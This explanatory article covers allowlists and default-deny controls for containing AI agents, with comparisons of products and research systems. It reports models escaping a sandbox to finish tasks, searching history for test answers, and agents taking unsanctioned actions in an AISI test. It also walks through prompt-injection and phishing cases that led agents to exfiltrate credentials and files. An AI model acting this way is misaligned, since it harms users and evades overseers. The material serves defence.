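# Allowlisting tools and endpoints to contain AI agents

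## What an allowlist is and what it means to contain an agent

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, over many steps, to pursue a given goal. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. An allowlist names the tools, commands and network addresses the agent may use, and the software that enforces the list blocks everything else. Companies use allowlists to contain their agents, which means limiting the damage an agent can do if it makes a mistake or someone uses it against its owner. Containment is difficult because an approved tool or website may itself be able to reach things that nobody approved.

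### A coding agent with four permissions

Suppose a software company uses an agent to fix bugs in a private repository, where it stores its source code. The agent is allowed to read the repository and install packages, which are ready-made code that other programmers publish in public registries. It is also allowed to call its model provider and write to an issue tracker, the website where customers report bugs and read the replies. The agent would struggle to do the job with less access. For instance, the model runs on the provider's servers, so the agent sends text there at every step.

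*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) describes how such an agent works. The agent takes in the goal, reasons over the text available to it (its context), picks a tool, fills in the arguments, and reads the result. It repeats these steps until it judges the goal met. Every result is added to the context, where it can influence the next choice. Because the agent picks its tools as it goes, nobody can tell which calls it will make by inspecting the software beforehand.

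Agents reach many of those tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools that run on separate servers. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and it has since become the de facto standard for business tools, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives each tool a unique name and a schema describing it, and is designed to let the model decide when to call it. The main MCP specification treats tools as arbitrary code execution and requires the user's consent before the application invokes one. The protocol cannot enforce that rule, so enforcement is up to whoever builds the application.

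Suppose a stranger files a bug report that asks the reader to run a script and post the output. The agent, whose job includes reading bug reports, reads it and runs the script. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, gives an example of this kind in which the script sends the latest commit message (a programmer's note on a change to the code) to the attacker's server. In this attack, called prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The result here is exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of an environment.

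An allowlist would stop that script at the last step because the attacker's server is not on the list of places the agent may contact. It is much less clear whether the list would prevent the leak if the planted instructions told the agent to paste the same data into a reply on the issue tracker, where customers can read it.

### Permission and exclusion

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *whitelist*, the older name for an allowlist, as a list of hosts, port numbers, running processes, applications and the like that an organisation has authorised on a system. Another NIST definition describes a policy of "default deny all or allow by exception", together with a clear and timely process for adding exceptions. Default deny means the system refuses anything not expressly permitted. A denylist names what is forbidden and lets the rest through.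 If the software company used a denylist of known file-sharing sites, it would let through a domain that an attacker registered this morning, whereas an allowlist would block that domain even if nobody had heard of it.

The preference for permission goes back to the era of shared mainframes. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protecting data on machines that many people use at once. One principle, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", an idea the paper credits to E. Glaser in 1965. The paper's first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, explains that designers of a large system will think too little about some of its parts, and that refusing access by default covers the parts they neglected. Mistakes are also easier to notice in a mechanism that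 grants permission, because they tend to keep out someone who should get in, whereas mistakes in a mechanism that excludes people tend to let the wrong person in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

For the coding agent, this second argument holds when the mistake is an omission. If the company leaves the package registry off the list, the first build fails and someone adds it. If the company lists more than the agent needs, nothing fails and the surplus permission goes unnoticed, which is the fault Saltzer and Schroeder found in exclusion. Two of their other principles apply here. Least privilege requires every program to run with the fewest privileges its job needs, and complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. Default deny doesn't guarantee either by itself, because someone still has to write a tight list and the checks still have to cover every route.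 The principles are still in use. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) builds a framework for agents around several of them, including least privilege and complete mediation.

Products do not always follow this definition exactly. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, an allow rule lets the agent use a tool without asking. An action that no rule covers may go to the user for approval, whereas strict default deny would block it.

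### What an entry can name

Some entries permit much more than others. The software company could write its list at one or more of these levels.

| What the entry names | An entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| A tool | The tracker's "add comment" tool, but not "delete issue" |
| A tool's arguments | "Add comment", for this one project only |
| A command | The command that runs the test suite |
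| A program | The package installer, and no other executable |
| A domain | The package registry's address |
| A method and path within a domain | Write requests to the tracker's issues path, and nowhere else on that site |

In Claude Code, an allow rule can permit only the command that displays a project's history, but removing one word from that rule permits everything the version-control program can do. An allow rule can also cover a group of MCP tools if it names their server. Deny rules can match the value of a single argument, but allow rules cannot use that form, because one acceptable argument does not make the whole call safe. Claude Code enforces all these rules outside the model, so nothing in a prompt can change them.

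Lists of domains tend to be long because software depends on many suppliers. OpenAI turns internet access off by default while Codex works on a cloud task. A customer who turns it on can choose a preset list of about seventy domains for common dependencies, including github.com and google.com. GitHub gives its Copilot agent a recommended list that covers operating-system packages, container registries (stores of ready-made software environments) and the package registries of about a dozen programming languages. On GitHub's list, a plain domain entry also allows every subdomain, while a full web address allows only that path on that host and anything under it.

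At the finest level, an allowlist filters requests by their contents. Every web request has a method, such as GET, which asks for a page, or POST, which sends data. OpenAI lets customers restrict Codex to GET and two other methods meant for retrieving information. For GitHub's agentic workflows, *Network Permissions* shows a list that allows an issues path on GitHub's programming interface, which is close to what the software company wants for its tracker. The firewall has to inspect encrypted traffic to filter this way. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) calls a list of addresses and ports "necessary but not sufficient" because an agent that may contact its model provider's address can also reach endpoints under an attacker's control through that same address.

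### The confinement problem

An allowlist is a means of containing an agent, and containment has its own definition. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else wrote. Access controls can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but they don't stop it from sending its owner the data the customer gave it. The customer will generally see no sign that this has happened.

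Lampson wanted to be able to confine "an arbitrary program" so that it could not leak data, whatever it did. He did not ask that every program still work under confinement. His examples of leaks range from the obvious, such as writing to a file that the program's owner can read, to the very odd. A program could encode data in the bill it sends for its services, or vary how hard it works the machine so that another program running at the same time can read the message from the system's performance. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel, because the program has a proper reason to use it, and the machine's load a covert channel, because nobody meant it to carry information.

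Total isolation, where a confined program calls no other program, would certainly work. Lampson thought this quite impractical and offered a weaker rule, transitivity, which requires that any untrusted program called by a confined program be confined too. A program counts as trusted only if the customer believes it will neither leak the data itself nor help the confined program leak it.

The software company cannot confine the package registry, the model provider or the issue tracker, because other firms run them. By putting them on the list it treats them as trusted in Lampson's sense, whether or not anyone has thought about it in those terms. The issue tracker can betray that trust without any dishonesty. It only has to publish the comments it receives, which is what it is for. (What an agent can affect in this indirect way, by causing an approved component to act for it, belongs to its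 reach.)

Lampson was concerned only with leaks, but an agent can also delete or corrupt things. Containing an agent therefore means limiting what it can affect or disclose, whatever it tries to do. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) defines confinement as a guarantee that the agent's effects leave its environment only through a monitor, and only after the monitor releases them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* contrasts supervising what an agent does with limiting what it is able to do.

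Neither definition implies that an agent behaves well within its limits. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness, the program that runs a model and carries out its tool calls, whose confinement limits the damage a hijacked model can do but does not prevent the hijacking. The harness also enforces whatever permissions a human has granted, even unwise ones. For example, it allows someone to give one agent both the project's source code and access to any host on the internet.

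### The confused deputy

A program can do harm without exceeding its permissions. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives a classic example, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. The compiler would also write debugging output to any file a user named. The company's billing records were in the same system directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

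Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having the user's authority for one job and its own for another, with no way to specify which authority it was using when it opened a file. The code was correct until the operators added the permission. Hardy proposed replacing file names with references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user without such a reference for the billing file could not have directed the compiler to write there. He also claimed that access lists do not solve the problem, but left the proof to the reader.

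The same problem arises with agents. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it as an agent accessing, on a user's behalf, a resource that the agent may access but the user may not. In its example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries and gets them from an agent that can read the personnel database, which the employee cannot. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what has changed since the problem arose with compilers. A probabilistic model, influenced by its prompt, now decides what to do. Authority passes along a chain of people, programs and services. Hostile instructions can now arrive in a document or an email instead of a direct request.

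The stranger with the fake bug report fits the pattern. They cannot read the private repository, so they ask the agent, which can. Hempel and colleagues point out that an agent in this position stays within its granted authority while violating the intent of its task. An allowlist that checks whether the agent may write to the tracker will therefore permit the write.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks of agents by three sources. Users may direct an agent to do harm, either maliciously or because they don't understand the command they are requesting. The model may take a harmful action that no one requested. Anthropic reports that its Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) to finish a task, and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Outside attackers may act through the tools, files and networks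 the agent uses. Narasimha's threat model covers a similar range, from malicious tool servers to what he calls benign failure, where the model errs without an adversary.

The same list can work well against one of these threats and badly against another. If an employee of the software company carelessly asks the agent to clear out old records, and deletion is not on the list, the agent cannot delete them. An employee with worse intentions may be able to change the list, because GitHub lets repository administrators add their own entries by default, although an organisation's owners can switch that off. If a model is stuck on a failing test and looks for the answer on an unlisted website, the list will block it, but a list of network addresses won't stop it from finding the answer in the repository's own history. An outside attacker cannot put his server on the company's list, but he can still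 open an account on the issue tracker or publish a package, as anyone can.

### Four positions

People who build and study these systems draw different conclusions from this. Their positions are partly compatible, and some authors hold more than one.

1. Narasimha argues that the model is not a security boundary, so that a default-deny list has to be enforced outside it and has to hold even when an attacker fully controls the agent.
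2. Anthropic came to regard an entry as a capability grant, which permits every function available at the listed destination, and on this view each entry should shrink to the functions that the task needs.
3. It is better to remove a route than to approve it, as Narasimha does with sandboxes for generated code, which typically get no access to outside networks at all.
4. Hempel and colleagues hold that legitimate work and the first step of an attack often look alike, so that a monitor should hold back a doubtful action while the agent carries on working, and release or refuse it before it becomes irreversible, in the light of what the agent did before and afterwards.

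## The case for default-deny lists enforced outside the model

The case for Narasimha's position, that a default-deny list has to be enforced outside the model, runs as follows.

1. A model's refusals are probabilistic, so an attacker who keeps trying will probably get a harmful action past them in the end.
2. A check outside the model gives the same answer whatever the model has come to believe.
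3. A default-deny list refuses everything that nobody approved, including actions that nobody imagined.
4. Anyone who wants a firm limit on what an agent can do should therefore put a default-deny list outside the model.

Good evidence supports the claim about refusals. The claim about outside checks depends on what counts as outside, and the conclusion is more limited than it may appear.

### Refusals are a matter of odds

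Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions planted in what they read, and the training works fairly well. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company, single attempts against its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time. The success rate rose to 5–6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted along the way. The stranger who files fake bug reports with the software company can easily file a hundred, and only one has to work.

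An attacker can do much better by going through the user. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent a colleague an email that looked like an ordinary request for help with a task. The colleague was fooled and launched Claude Code with the attached prompt. The prompt read like routine instructions, but following it meant leaking the colleague's credentials. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude exfiltrated the credentials in 24 of those runs.

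Anthropic explains that its model-level defences rely on what the user intends. Here the user had supplied the instructions, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect, and a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. Anthropic concludes that only controls in the environment work in such a case. Egress controls can block the transfer whatever anyone intended, and file system limits can keep the credentials out of reach.

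All 24 runs used the same prompt, so they don't measure how often phishing would work on Claude in general. This hardly matters for the argument, because an attacker needs only one reliable prompt.

### Putting the list in the prompt

An easier alternative to enforcing an allowlist outside the model is to write it into the model's instructions and tell the model to follow it. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared this approach with a proxy that hides the forbidden tools from the model.

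Uppala, an independent researcher, built a registry of 507 MCP tools for real services such as Stripe and Slack and tagged each tool with a business area, such as payments or analytics. Each agent's role entitled it to use tools from one area. Uppala wrote 200 tasks by hand in which the most suitable tool was outside the agent's area. Fifty tasks named the forbidden operation, fifty only implied it, fifty led up to it with a harmless first request, and fifty relied on false authority. In one of the false-authority tasks, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a refund.

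The table gives the share of the 200 tasks in which each model picked a tool it had no right to use.

| Model | All tools visible, no guidance | All tools visible, allowlist in the prompt | Proxy hides the forbidden tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The written list helped Llama a lot and Qwen only a little. Claims of authority were the most effective trick against Haiku, which chose the forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and in 22% with the list. Uppala stresses that nobody could have predicted these differences from the models' general ability, so a company can't know in advance how well its model will comply. Size is also a practical problem, since Uppala estimates that an allowlist for a registry of 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens (the units of text a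 model processes) to every request.

The percentages probably overstate the danger, because Uppala required the models to call a tool on every task. A further test let them decline and included 100 requests that the agent's authorised tools could not satisfy. With the list in its prompt, Haiku called no tool for 99% of these requests, the same rate as through the proxy, while Llama declined only 13%. All three models are also small and, by late 2026, some way behind the best. For both reasons, it would be a mistake to quote 37% as the failure rate of a current coding agent. But the argument requires only that the failure rate be above zero and hard to know in advance, and the study supports both.

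The 0% in the last column follows from the design of the proxy, as Uppala acknowledges, and would be the same for any model and any wording of the task. The proxy sits between the agent and the tool servers, and the agent presents a signed token identifying its role. When the agent requests the list of tools, the proxy returns only those whose tags match the role. The study counts a failure when the model selects a tool from the wrong area, and the proxy hides those tools from the model. The proxy checks the role again when a call arrives, in case the model invents the name of a hidden tool or picks it up from planted text.

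The guarantee is narrow. Uppala assumes that the token issuer is honest and that nobody has tampered with the registry. The proxy offers no protection if an attacker steals the token-signing key, if an attacker controls a tool server and inserts malicious tool descriptions, or if the agent hands the job to a second agent with wider permissions. The measure also excludes harm an agent does with tools it is entitled to use, so an analytics agent that leaked every record it could read through its own analytics tools would still score 0%.

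When Uppala gave each model 140 ordinary requests, the proxy refused no authorised calls. Showing the models fewer tools did affect how well they chose among them. Llama completed more of the requests through the proxy than with the list in its prompt (82% against 78%), while Qwen completed fewer (49% against 61%).

### What counts as outside

Narasimha writes about agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. His central assumption is "we grant the attacker the agent", meaning that once an injection succeeds, the attacker chooses every tool the agent calls and every argument it passes. He instead trusts the operating-system kernel, the policy software, the gateway in front of the tools and the service that verifies identities. He works through four attacks on paper and reports no measurements.

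In that design, the agent has no network route to the interface that controls the cluster and has to go through tool servers that hold the credentials. Narasimha nevertheless puts a second set of rules at the interface itself. If an attacker steals a token and bypasses the gateway, these rules still apply and can, for instance, bar an agent from deleting a running service.

Products differ in how far outside the model their checks sit. Claude Code enforces its permission rules outside the model but within the program that runs the agent. NVIDIA considers this too close, and describes guardrails inside the process they are meant to guard as "the critical failure mode". It has released OpenShell, an open-source runtime in which other companies' agents can run unmodified. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes a supervisor program that starts first, applies the limits on files and privileges,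 and only then launches the agent as a restricted process. NVIDIA compares this design to a web browser, which isolates each tab and checks permissions itself.

NVIDIA is promoting its own software here, but Anthropic concedes much of the point. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and Anthropic accepts that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get that process to run something unconfined. The original version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), and no component had the authority to grant an exception. Because any fault at start-up made the whole product unusable, Anthropic later moved the part that communicates with the model out of the virtual machine, but kept the code that Claude runs inside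 it.

A check outside the model may still be bypassed if another component can waive it at the model's request, because an attacker can try to persuade the model to make that request. The check is protected from this attack if nobody can waive it while the agent is running. If only a person can waive it, the protection depends on that person.

### Actions nobody foresaw

Saltzer and Schroeder argued for granting access only by explicit permission because designers overlook things. Their argument is stronger for agents, which look for ways around obstacles. Anthropic has found that more capable models make fewer errors but are better at reaching a goal by unexpected paths, "often by routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down". A denylist doesn't block those paths because it contains only the restrictions that somebody wrote down.

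AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out what the models could do. Some of the agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations outside the test. If the institute had allowlisted only the test's own machines, it would have blocked those actions without having to predict them.

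A default-deny list blocks only actions that require a tool or endpoint not on the list, so it won't stop an agent that finds an unexpected use for a tool it already has.

### One request that passes and one that fails

Suppose the software company's agent needs a package to fix a bug, so it runs the installer, which contacts the public registry. It also runs the script from the stranger's bug report, which tries to send the latest commit message to the stranger's server. The model treats both actions as part of the job. The sequence below combines steps from several products.

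1. The agent asks which tools it has. The gateway offers the shell, which runs commands, and the tracker's "add comment" tool, but leaves out "delete issue". The installer and the script both need only the shell, so this step stops neither.
2. The agent calls the shell, and the harness compares each command with its rules. If the company approves any command that runs inside the sandbox, as one mode of Claude Code does, both commands pass.
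3. The operating system starts each command as a confined process. It can write to the project folder and little else, it has no direct route to the network, and any program it starts inherits the same limits.
4. Each process tries to open a connection. A firewall leaves the egress proxy as the only place it can reach.
5. The proxy compares each destination with the list. It finds the registry and passes the installer's request. It doesn't find the stranger's server, so it refuses the connection, and the commit message stays where it was.

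If the bug report had instead asked the agent to delete an issue, the attack would have failed earlier. The model would not have seen a tool for deleting issues, and even if the report had named one, the check on calls would have refused it.

Limits enforced by the operating system make up for a weakness in Claude Code's command rules. Claude Code checks a command's text against those rules before running it, but the text may reveal little about what the command will do. As Anthropic points out, the operating system's limits apply to the running process, so they hold even if an approved command does more than its name suggests.

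The firewall step matters because programs normally learn about a proxy from a setting, which a hostile program can ignore. GitHub's *Security Architecture* instead has the kernel redirect the agent's traffic, so neither the agent nor its tool servers need any changes. The traffic passes through firewall rules on the host machine, address rules in the agent's container (an isolated package of software) and finally the proxy's list of domains. According to GitHub, an attacker would have to defeat all three to get data out. It identifies one way the system could fail open, which is if someone with full control of the host removes the firewall rules.

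A proxy may refuse a connection even when the name is on the list. Claude Code's proxy looks up the address behind an approved name and refuses the connection if the name leads only to the user's own machine or to certain internal addresses, such as the one cloud servers use to fetch information about themselves. OpenShell makes a similar check.

Some designs also keep secrets away from the agent, so that a leak would reveal less. The agents in GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) must call a model provider, which requires a secret token. GitHub keeps that token in a separate proxy that carries the agents' model traffic. It keeps the credentials for MCP tools with the gateway, which runs in its own container.

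### Three products compared

Claude Code, Codex cloud and OpenShell all start with an empty allowlist or no network access, but they differ in what they enforce and when.

| | Claude Code | Codex cloud | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where commands run | The user's own machine | A container that OpenAI manages | A sandbox on a local machine or a cluster |
| Network access at the start | No approved domains inside the sandbox, which the user must turn on | None once setup has finished | No approved destinations |
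| What a network rule can name | A domain, with or without a port | A domain, plus a limit on HTTP methods | A host, a port and the calling program, plus optional HTTP methods and paths |
| Response to an unlisted destination | Usually a question to the user, or a refusal in strict mode | A refusal | A refusal, with a request to the operator |

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Its built-in file tools, MCP servers and web-fetching tool are outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's list of domains does not limit them. Anthropic warns that the sandbox is "not a complete isolation boundary" and advises users who want a single boundary to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

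The network and file restrictions depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's keys, while an agent with unrestricted file access could tamper with the system to gain network access. For the same reason, sandboxed commands normally cannot write to Claude Code's settings, where they might otherwise grant themselves more permissions.

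It is worth asking how this sandbox would handle the phishing prompt. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user has protected them. The attacker's server would not be on the list, but in an ordinary interactive session Claude Code would then ask the user whether to allow it, and this user has already fallen for the email. A strict setting refuses unlisted hosts without asking. Only with that setting, or an administrator's equivalent, does the product's default-deny list match the one in the argument. (Whether people pay attention to such questions is a separate problem.)

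OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two phases in Codex cloud. The setup phase installs the software the project needs, with access to the network and any secrets the customer has configured. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work offline unless the customer has chosen otherwise. When an offline agent reads the stranger's bug report, it has no secrets from setup to leak and nowhere to send the code. The risk moves to the setup phase, when a malicious package could run with access to both the secrets and the network.

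On a user's own computer, Codex still starts without network access, but turning the network on gives it unrestricted access unless the user also turns on a separate proxy feature. The proxy's list of permitted destinations starts empty, and deny rules always override allow rules.

OpenShell has the most detailed rules of the three. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes a proxy that refuses a connection unless a single entry matches its host, its port and the program that opened it. The proxy identifies the program from the kernel's records, so a program can't simply claim to be another. It also records a cryptographic hash of the program's file on first use and refuses the connection if someone later swaps the file.

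NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* gives an example close to what the software company needs. One entry lets three named programs read from GitHub's programming interface. Another lets the package installer and Node, which runs JavaScript, read from the package registry. Each entry opens its destination only to the programs it names, not to every program on the machine. This makes the stranger's task harder, but how much harder depends on the program. Node will run any JavaScript the agent writes, so naming Node is a much looser rule than naming a tool that does one thing.

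Both entries are read-only, which OpenShell translates into the HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. NVIDIA's entry for GitHub switches on blocking for requests that use other methods. Its entry for the registry leaves OpenShell's documented default in place, which logs the violation but forwards the request, so an agent's attempt to publish a package would go through even though the entry is meant to allow only downloads. NVIDIA recommends the logging mode for learning what an agent needs, and blocking once the rules have proved correct.

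OpenShell and Claude Code share another permissive default. If the operating system lacks a feature that the protection requires, Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox, and OpenShell drops its limits on files and issues a high-severity warning. Each has a setting that makes it refuse to start instead. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, refusing to start would be the better default. The case for enforcement outside the model depends on limits that hold without anybody's cooperation, and a company that installs either product and keeps the default settings may not have them.

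### A limit on damage

How much a check protects depends on what the list permits. If the software company lists a site where anyone can upload files, the proxy will let the agent send the company's source code there. NVIDIA tells its users that every permitted endpoint is a potential path for exfiltration, and Anthropic has seen data leave through a domain that its own product needed to work.

People who defend default deny mostly accept this, and their claim is weaker than the one being objected to. Anthropic divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training has reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage has grown as agents gain access to more things. A list enforced outside the model is meant to cap the damage, and the cap applies even if someone has badly misjudged the likelihood. A prediction of the phishing exercise's result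 based on Opus 4.7's 0.1% would have been wrong by a factor of nearly a thousand, but a strict egress list that left out the attacker's server would still have blocked the transfer.

For the software company, the list reduces the places where the agent can send source code from the whole internet to the model provider, the registry and the tracker. Someone can then work out what would happen to a stolen file sent to each of the three. The list doesn't stop the agent from sending private code to a permitted destination, such as in a reply on the tracker. Preventing that still depends on the model's judgement, so default deny doesn't remove the chance that the model will get it wrong.

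The value of the cap therefore depends on the entries. A list of three services that the company has examined is a real limit. OpenAI's preset of about seventy domains for Codex includes github.com, where anyone can open an account. A company that enables the whole preset without restricting HTTP methods gets fairly little protection from the cap.

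## The case for narrowing what each entry permits

Anthropic learned how much one allowlist entry can permit when data left Claude Cowork through the company's own domain. The domain was on Cowork's allowlist because Cowork cannot work without contacting Anthropic's servers. Someone outside the company reported the flaw. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a credential for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The egress proxy allowed the uploads because their destination was on the allowlist, which did not restrict whose account they used.

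Anthropic repaired the flaw by adding another proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine. It passes requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the session's own token, so it blocks requests that use a credential an attacker has planted in a file. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because the servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

Before the incident, Anthropic treated the allowlist as a filter on which sites Claude could reach. It now describes each entry as a capability grant, because listing its own address had permitted uploads to any Anthropic account, which nobody had decided to allow. On this view, a list of names is too coarse because it doesn't limit what Claude can do at each site.

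The repair works because this leak required someone else's account. A leak through the software company's issue tracker would pass a check on the account, because the agent would post private code with the company's own credential, using the comment function it needs for its job. To stop that leak, the company needs rules about what the agent posts or what it read before posting.

### Limiting the values a tool may receive

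*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a system that checks the arguments of each call as well as the name of the tool. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to BillPay. The agent then reads a tool result in which an attacker has planted a request to pay the same amount to Mallory instead. An allowlist that names only the payment tool permits both payments because it doesn't restrict the recipient.

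1. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a separate model turns the user's request into rules. This model sees only the request and tool definitions that the operator has reviewed, so planted text cannot influence it.
2. The resulting rule permits one payment, with BillPay as the recipient and $100 as the amount.
3. When the agent proposes a payment, an ordinary program with no model in it compares the call with the rule. It passes a payment to BillPay and refuses one to Mallory.
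4. The payment to BillPay uses up the rule's budget, so the program refuses a second one.

Sometimes the user doesn't know the value, as when they ask the agent to pay whatever a certain bill says. The rule then specifies a source, and the recipient must appear in what the agent read from that bill. If the agent needs a step the rules left out, an isolated reviewing model decides whether the user's request justifies it. The agent then proposes the call again, and the program checks it as usual.

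Li and colleagues measured how often such attacks need only a changed argument. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, travel, banking and Slack tasks and plants attacks in the data the agent reads. Of the 609 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal that they could classify, 85 (14%) required the attacker to use only tools that the task already needed. In banking, the figure was 42 out of 144 (29%). An allowlist of tool names would not block these attacks, even if it were rewritten for every task to permit only the tools that task needs.

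The argument checks also provide much of ToolFence's protection. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, removing them from the full system raised the share of attacks that succeeded against a Llama 3.3 agent from 5.1% to 24.0%, and barely changed the share of tasks the agent completed.

ToolFence still fails when the user supplies the wrong value. In a test of 285 unauthorised calls, the full rules admitted five, all from one task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. These calls passed because the user had named the recipient, as the rule required. Li and colleagues call this an intrinsic limit of checking where a value came from. The phishing prompt that fooled Anthropic's employee would exploit the same limit, because the employee supplied the instructions.

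*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally distinguishes approving a tool from approving a call. If a user approves a message-sending tool, planted instructions can make the agent use it to send private data. If the user approves one exact reply, an injected call passes only when it is identical to that reply. An attacker who sees only the messages then learns nothing new. An attacker who also sees when each step happens can see whether the reply went out early, and so learn whether the private data matched it. This is a covert channel in Lampson's sense, though it reveals very little.

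### Tracking where data came from

A rule about arguments requires someone to know the right value, or at least the right source, and nobody knows in advance what a reply to a bug report should say. Information-flow rules avoid this problem by restricting what may influence an action and where data may go. As *Flowsh* (2026) summarises the method, the system labels each input, carries the labels along as the agent uses the data, and checks every tool call against its rules before the call runs.

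The simplest scheme has two pairs of labels. Data is trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written it, and public or secret, depending on who may read it. When an agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label from each pair, so a summary of an untrusted page and a secret file is untrusted and secret. A finer scheme replaces "secret" with a set of permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both.

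*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email them the summary. The document contains planted instructions to send internal data to an outside address.

| What happens | Labels on what the agent has read so far |
|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Trusted, public |
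| The agent reads the vendor's document | Untrusted, public |
| The agent reads an internal file | Untrusted, secret |
| The agent tries to email the outside address | Untrusted, secret, so the system refuses |

The FORGE system refuses any action that sends information outside and depends on both untrusted input and secret data. An email based only on a vendor's document would pass, since it contains nothing secret. FORGE records every message, tool call and result in a graph and links each one to the earlier events that may have influenced it. To check an action, it follows these links backwards, including through other agents.

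*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that starts from stricter rules. Any consequential action must be based only on trusted data, and information may go only to people entitled to read it. In the example, an agent that had read the vendor's document could no longer send any email, including the summary the user wanted.

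FIDES avoids this problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. It stores the vendor's document under a name, and the planning model sees only the name. A second model, which has no tools, reads the document and writes the summary, which FIDES also stores under a name. The planning model then calls the email tool to send the named summary to the user. The planted instructions may corrupt the summary, but they cannot change who receives it, because the model that chose the recipient never read them. If the planning model needs information from the hidden text, FIDES can limit the second model's answer to yes or no, which leaves an attacker little way to influence the plan.

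For the software company, FORGE's rule would stop the leak that a list of domains lets through. An agent that posts stolen code on the tracker has read both the stranger's report, which is untrusted, and the repository, which is secret. But an honest reply saying that the bug is fixed would carry the same labels, so the rule would block it too. Hiding the report would not help much, since the agent has to read it to find out what to fix.

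Labels stay attached to data when the agent copies or summarises it. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the labels do not cover everything an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools. They consider it too restrictive to prevent those inferences too, because that would mean forbidding almost any visible action once the agent had read a secret.

### Judging a tool before admitting it

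The rules so far assume that a tool does what its description says. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) test that assumption before the agent may use the tool. They collected eight benign MCP tools and eight malicious variants of real open-source tools. The variants kept their original descriptions and outward functions. One converted PDF files correctly but also sent their contents to a remote server.

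ToolGuardian gathers evidence in four stages. It reads a tool's description, records its requests to the operating system, runs it against imitation services and finally analyses its source code. It turns the evidence into facts and applies logical rules to them. One simple rule rejects any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network. The table shows the results of applying the rules to the 16 tools as the evidence accumulated.

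| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected | Benign tools rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 50% |
| Adding system calls | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 81% |
| Adding trial runs | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 88% |
| Adding source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 81% |

The descriptions were useless because the malicious tools had copied theirs. Surprisingly, the most detailed evidence, the source code, made the results slightly worse overall. For example, it showed that a benign tool for controlling a terminal could run programs and capture the screen, so the rules rejected the tool.

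The 88% also leaves out how ToolGuardian treated the tools it admitted. At that stage it placed all eight benign tools and the two remaining malicious ones in the same category, admission with restrictions. Someone still has to decide what those restrictions are, and the category doesn't show which tools are dangerous.

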